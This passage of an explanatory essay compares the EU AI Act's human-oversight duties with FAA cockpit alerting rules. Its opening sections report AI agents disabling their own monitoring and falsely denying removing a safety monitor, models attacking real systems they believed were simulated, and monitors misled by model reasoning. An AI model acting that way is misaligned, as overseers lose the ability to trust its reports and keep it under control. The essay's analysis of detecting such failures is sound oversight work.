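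### Failures the model does not recognise

Rewarding honesty can only lead a model to report what it knows. OpenAI found that almost all unadmitted failures happened because ambiguous instructions confused the model or it did not realise it had made a mistake. The same model writes the answer and the confession, so a misunderstanding can affect both. For example, a model that mistook a live database for a test copy could honestly report that it had followed every instruction.

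The judge may also miss this, since it has no list of correct answers. It can check an admission by looking at the one fault the model points out, but it would have to search the whole answer to check a claim that nothing went wrong.

A specific question sometimes reveals more than a general report. When Anthropic asked the internal research model whether it had been explaining away evidence, it at least partly admitted this every time, and in 28% of its answers it concluded that its surroundings were real after all. But someone had to suspect the problem before asking. Barak and colleagues also note that a model might confess honestly when asked about a problem but not disclose problems people didn't know to ask about. They suggest that a model's written reasoning can sometimes reveal these unexpected problems.

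Asking a model in advance how it would behave is even less informative. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models' predictions of their own behaviour correlated at only 0.04 with what they did. Showing models the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24, but predictions about "capable AI agents in general" did just as well, at 0.28.

### Checking reports against an independent record

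According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October that an agent had falsely denied removing a safety monitor. An operator can detect a false denial only by comparing it with evidence the agent did not write, such as a log of its commands and their results. The agent must not be able to edit or switch off that log, just as a grid's alarm monitor must keep working when the alarms fail.

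Software can help compare an agent's report with the record of its work. Yang and colleagues built a detector that extracts the claims from a report and checks each against that record. On 419 real reports, it scored 93% on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising faithful and unfaithful reports. The same underlying model scored about 13 points lower when the researchers simply asked it to find unfaithful claims. The detector can't confirm or refute a claim about something nobody logged.

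An agent's private reasoning isn't an independent record, even if the agent did not write it for the operator. In July 2026, Anthropic said its models appeared to attack real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. It now says it should not have made such strong claims based only on the models' stated beliefs.

One of its automated monitors made a similar mistake. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 run when it could see the model's reasoning, which led it to conclude that nothing was real, and about 50% when the reasoning was removed. But removing the reasoning would not always help. The monitor caught the internal research model's incident largely because that model's reasoning described the harm, which was hard to detect from the actions alone.

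## What the EU AI Act and aviation rules require of warnings

The EU's AI Act will require companies to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. It does not specify when such a system must warn its operator or what the warning should look like. US rules for airliners specify the colours and urgency levels of cockpit alerts and require manufacturers to show that pilots can understand the alerts. The airliner rules do not set a maximum rate of false alarms.

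### What Article 14 asks for

The AI Act gives separate duties to the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, such as a hospital or bank, which uses it. The Act has no short name for the person who watches the system while it runs. "Operator" in the Act means the businesses involved, including the provider and the deployer (definitions on artificialintelligenceact.eu).

The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online text that includes the amendments of July 2026, lists what the provider must enable the overseeing person to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

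- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it well enough to detect and address "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance"
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state

Of the four conditions of effective oversight, the list covers knowledge and the power to act. Only its first item comes close to requiring a signal. An operator can't detect an anomaly without some evidence of it, but the evidence need not come from the system. The article allows a provider to build an alert into the software, to tell the deployer to have staff check twenty cases by hand every day, or to do both. It sets no form, threshold or time limit for a signal, and no test of whether a signal works.

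Recital 73 of the Act goes further by calling it essential, "as appropriate", for systems to have mechanisms that guide and inform the operator about whether, when and how to intervene. Recitals explain the Act's purpose but do not themselves create duties. Almost any signal would fit this recital, though a system with no signal would be hard to reconcile with it.

The AI Act's duty on automation bias covers people's awareness of the bias, not their behaviour. A paragraph in the manual might satisfy it, although some people in the Wharton research on chatbots followed the AI even when they knew it was wrong. A 2025 law article, *Automation bias in the AI Act*, discusses how hard the awareness requirement is to enforce and finds that the Act, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

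Article 14 is much more specific about systems that identify people remotely, for example from camera images. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum work.

### Manuals, backups and logs

Article 13 of the AI Act requires the provider's instructions to state how accurate the system is, which known circumstances could affect that accuracy and, when appropriate, what input data the system needs. For a tool that reads blood oxygen from a finger clip, the manual might warn that cold hands cause false readings. A nurse could learn about such general risks from the manual, but not that a particular patient's clip has just slipped.

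Under Article 15, systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, for example through backups or fail-safe plans. This requirement applies to the decision logic, so a system could meet it by switching to a backup sensor without alerting anyone. The operator might never learn that the backup was now the only working sensor.

Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, to monitor the system, and to keep its logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. That duty depends on someone noticing the problem, so a hospital whose tool doesn't report sensor faults may have no reason to suspend it until a patient is harmed.

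### When the duties apply

None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them because neither the technical standards nor the national authorities were ready. *National Law Review* gives examples of the systems in each group.

| High-risk system | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses in Annex III, such as hiring, credit and critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
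| AI in products under EU safety law (Annex I), such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market before their date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Systems already on the market and intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The exemption for older systems covers every unit of a model, so a provider that lawfully sold one unit before the cutoff date can keep selling identical ones without meeting the new duties. A significant design change ends the exemption, so a provider that adds a major new warning function might have to make the entire product comply with the Act.

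European standards may supply the details that Article 14 leaves out. Once the EU lists a standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to have met the corresponding legal duties. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (July 2026) explained that the postponement would give the standards committee time to publish its work. In the meantime, providers can use national guidance such as the *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, but following it creates no such presumption.

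### The cockpit alerting rule

The US rule on airliner alerts, in force in its present form since 2011, appears in FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022). Every alert must give pilots the information they need to identify the problem and decide on any action. Pilots must be able to notice and understand it in all foreseeable conditions, including when several alerts come at once. The rule sets three levels of urgency:

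| Level | Crew must know | Crew must respond | Colour | Senses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Immediately | Immediately | Red | At least two |
| Caution | Immediately | Later | Amber or yellow | At least two |
| Advisory | Yes, but not immediately | Possibly later | Any except red or green | Usually one |

A warning or caution might combine a light with a sound, or a message with a vibrating control column.

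Designers must also minimise the effects of false and nuisance alerts. The FAA's *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010) defines a false alert as one caused by a failure in the alerting system, and a nuisance alert as one that is inappropriate or unnecessary at the time, although the system is working as designed. If a false alert interferes with flying, pilots must be able to silence it. The control must not be so easy to reach that they use it out of habit, and the cockpit must show clearly that the alert is silenced. Under the guidance, pulling circuit breakers cannot be the main way to silence an alert.

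Another recommended tool is the "umbrella" message, which replaces several alerts that share a cause. For example, a single message about an engine shutdown can replace separate messages about that engine's generator and hydraulic pump. The crew of Air France 447 had no such message for their airspeed fault.

The rule standardises how an alert looks and sounds more than when it appears. None of these requirements specifies how far two sensors may differ before an alert appears, or the maximum number of nuisance alerts per hour.

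### How a manufacturer shows compliance

The FAA recommends that the manufacturer involve the agency early and draw up a plan for showing compliance. The manufacturer then evaluates the alerts through some combination of analysis, laboratory tests, simulation and flight tests. Pilots with various backgrounds and levels of expertise try the alerts, individually and together, in a realistic cockpit. This evaluation counts towards approval but is not enough by itself.

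The safety analysis should also cover failures of the alerts themselves, including cases where an alert fails at the same time as the condition it is meant to report occurs. Both kinds of check were relevant to the 737 MAX, whose simulator tests were incomplete and whose disagreement alert was broken. The FAA had published its guidance more than six years before the MAX entered service, but the guidance did not prevent these problems. It describes one acceptable way to show compliance and is not mandatory.

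### The 2022 law on crew alerting

After the MAX crashes, Congress made a modern alerting system a condition of certification. The law, as reproduced by FindLaw, requires the system to distinguish warnings, cautions and advisories and to help the crew prioritise corrective actions. Helping the crew prioritise actions goes further than ranking alerts, because the most urgent alert may not show them what to do first.

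Congress first required such a system in 2020. AIN's *Appropriations Deal Eases Boeing's Max Cert Burden* (2022) reports that an amendment in December 2022 let Boeing certify the MAX 7 and MAX 10 without one. In exchange, the U.S. Code now requires the angle-of-attack and stall-warning upgrades across the MAX fleet.

These additions should help a crew with a faulty vane but would do little for one facing several unrelated faults. Congress allowed the MAX to keep alerting systems that Aviation Week describes as antiquated. The exemption has one safety argument in its favour, which is that pilots who move between MAX models will find similar alerts in all of them.

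### Machine learning in aircraft

The European Commission must take the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes aviation rules, but those requirements do not apply directly to most aircraft equipment. In a 2024 concept paper on machine learning, which preceded its draft rules, EASA asks designers to monitor whether inputs stay within the conditions for which they have established the system's performance. The system should indicate to users when inputs fall outside those conditions.

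That is a direct request for a signal about a non-conformity, which Article 14 only implies. The designer still has to decide how unusual an input must be before the system alerts the pilot. If a detector checked one camera image every second and flagged 1% of ordinary images, it would interrupt the pilot about once every 100 seconds on average.

### A triage tool with a loose sensor

Suppose an emergency department uses an AI tool to rank waiting patients by urgency from their pulse, blood pressure and blood oxygen. One patient's finger clip slips and reads 98% oxygen when the true figure is 86%. The tool moves the patient down the queue, even though its software has detected that the reading does not fit their fast pulse and earlier results.

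| Question | AI Act | Aviation rule, if it applied |
|---|---|---|
| Must the nurse get a message? | Not explicitly; training and regular manual checks might be enough | Yes, if the tool has only one oxygen sensor |
| What must the message contain? | Not specified | The problem and any action to take |
| How must it look and sound? | Not specified | Amber or yellow, with a sound or vibration, if it is a caution |
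| How large must the mismatch be? | Not specified | No figure |
| How many false alarms are acceptable? | Not specified | The designer must minimise their effects, but there is no figure |
| What must the hospital do? | Assign trained staff, monitor the tool and keep logs | Outside this rule |

The FAA's guidance would call for an alert if the tool's only clip failed. If the tool had several clips, the failure of one might not need an alert, because the tool could rely on the others. Two clips would not be enough for that, just as two vanes were not enough on the MAX.

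A caution seems the right level, because the nurse should know at once that the ranking may be wrong but can finish helping another patient before measuring the oxygen again. The message could read "Bed 4: oxygen reading doubtful, measure again".

Nuisance alerts would probably be the harder problem. If 40 patients' clips each slip twice an hour, a nurse watching all of them will get 80 alerts an hour. If nine in ten slips resolve within ten seconds, delaying each alert by that long would leave 8 an hour, which is within the limits that alarm standards set for industrial plants.

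The aviation rule also requires an alert to disappear when its condition ends. But once the clip works again and the sensor fault is over, the patient may still be in the wrong place in the queue. The alert should therefore warn of a doubtful ranking and stay on until the tool or a nurse has corrected it. The A320 crew at Perth had a similar problem because the airspeeds had already recovered when they compared them.

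A real triage tool could fall under both Annex III and medical-device law. If so, it would go through the medical-device assessment under the 2026 amendment, but the earlier date of December 2027 may still apply. Medical-device law would also impose its own alarm requirements, so the nurse would not depend on the AI Act alone.

### Should the law specify the signal?

When machines follow the same rules, people can apply what they have learned on one to another. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) recommends standardising alerts across manufacturers to reduce confusion and increase trust. This recommendation is plausible rather than well established, because it rests on only one of the 12 articles reviewed, which was about collision-avoidance systems in cars. Precise rules are also easier to enforce, because an inspector can check whether a caution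 is amber but will struggle to check whether operators remain aware of automation bias.

The main argument against detailed rules is that AI has too many uses for one kind of signal. A loan officer who has days to review an application doesn't need an alert that engages two senses. Even a critic of Article 14 accepts, in the forum post *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, that a law for every field will naturally be vague. The critic objects instead that Article 14 does not seriously address known problems with oversight, such as people detecting fewer failures when they trust an accurate system more.

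Detailed rules can also become outdated. The original cockpit rule, which took effect in 1977, prescribed coloured lights and stayed unchanged for more than 30 years. When the FAA revised it in 2010, the agency considered newer systems more effective because they combine sight, sound and touch. Rules for AI displays could become outdated sooner if they specified a particular kind of screen or chatbot message.

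The variety of uses is a good reason not to impose one colour scheme on all AI, but a weaker reason to reject separate standards for each sector. The EU is already relying more on sector rules. Its 2026 amendment moves AI in machinery out of the Act's main requirements and into machinery law, which must offer a consistent level of protection. Detailed signals make the most sense where operators have little time and work with equipment from several manufacturers, as nurses often do.

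### What overseers ask for and how to test it

People who oversee AI want more than clear alerts. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops with four groups of three people from psychology and computer science. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They had better experiences when they used the AI's known weaknesses to find undeserved points, or focused on borderline cases.

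The workshop participants asked for a clear role, insight into the AI's abilities and decisions, a meaningful part in the work, and contact with other overseers and the AI. Article 14 covers insight into the AI but contains little about meaningful work or contact with other overseers. The group was small, and the workshops did not establish whether meeting these requests would help people catch more errors.

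Regulators could test this even if they left the choice of signal to providers. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests cannot easily cover a requirement for effective oversight. A checklist can confirm that a tool has an override button and explains its answers, but this would prove little about whether oversight is effective. *TechDispatch* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), lists as mistaken the assumptions that operators have appropriate ways to override a system and that transparency improves oversight.

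Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding goals for oversight: people take over when the AI fails, detect its errors, or work with it so well that together they do better than either alone. Testers could measure oversight of the triage tool directly by simulating slipped clips and recording how many nurses noticed and measured the oxygen again before the patient had waited too long.

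Such a test needs many participants. If 18 of 20 nurses noticed the fault, the observed rate would be 90%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 68% to 99%. With 180 of 200, it would run from about 85% to 94%. The provider might also have to repeat the test after a major software update or for a hospital with very different staffing.

Like drivers in a simulator, nurses in a test may be more alert than usual. Planting a few faults during ordinary shifts would give a more realistic result, but testers would have to use fictional patients so that a missed fault could not delay anyone's treatment.
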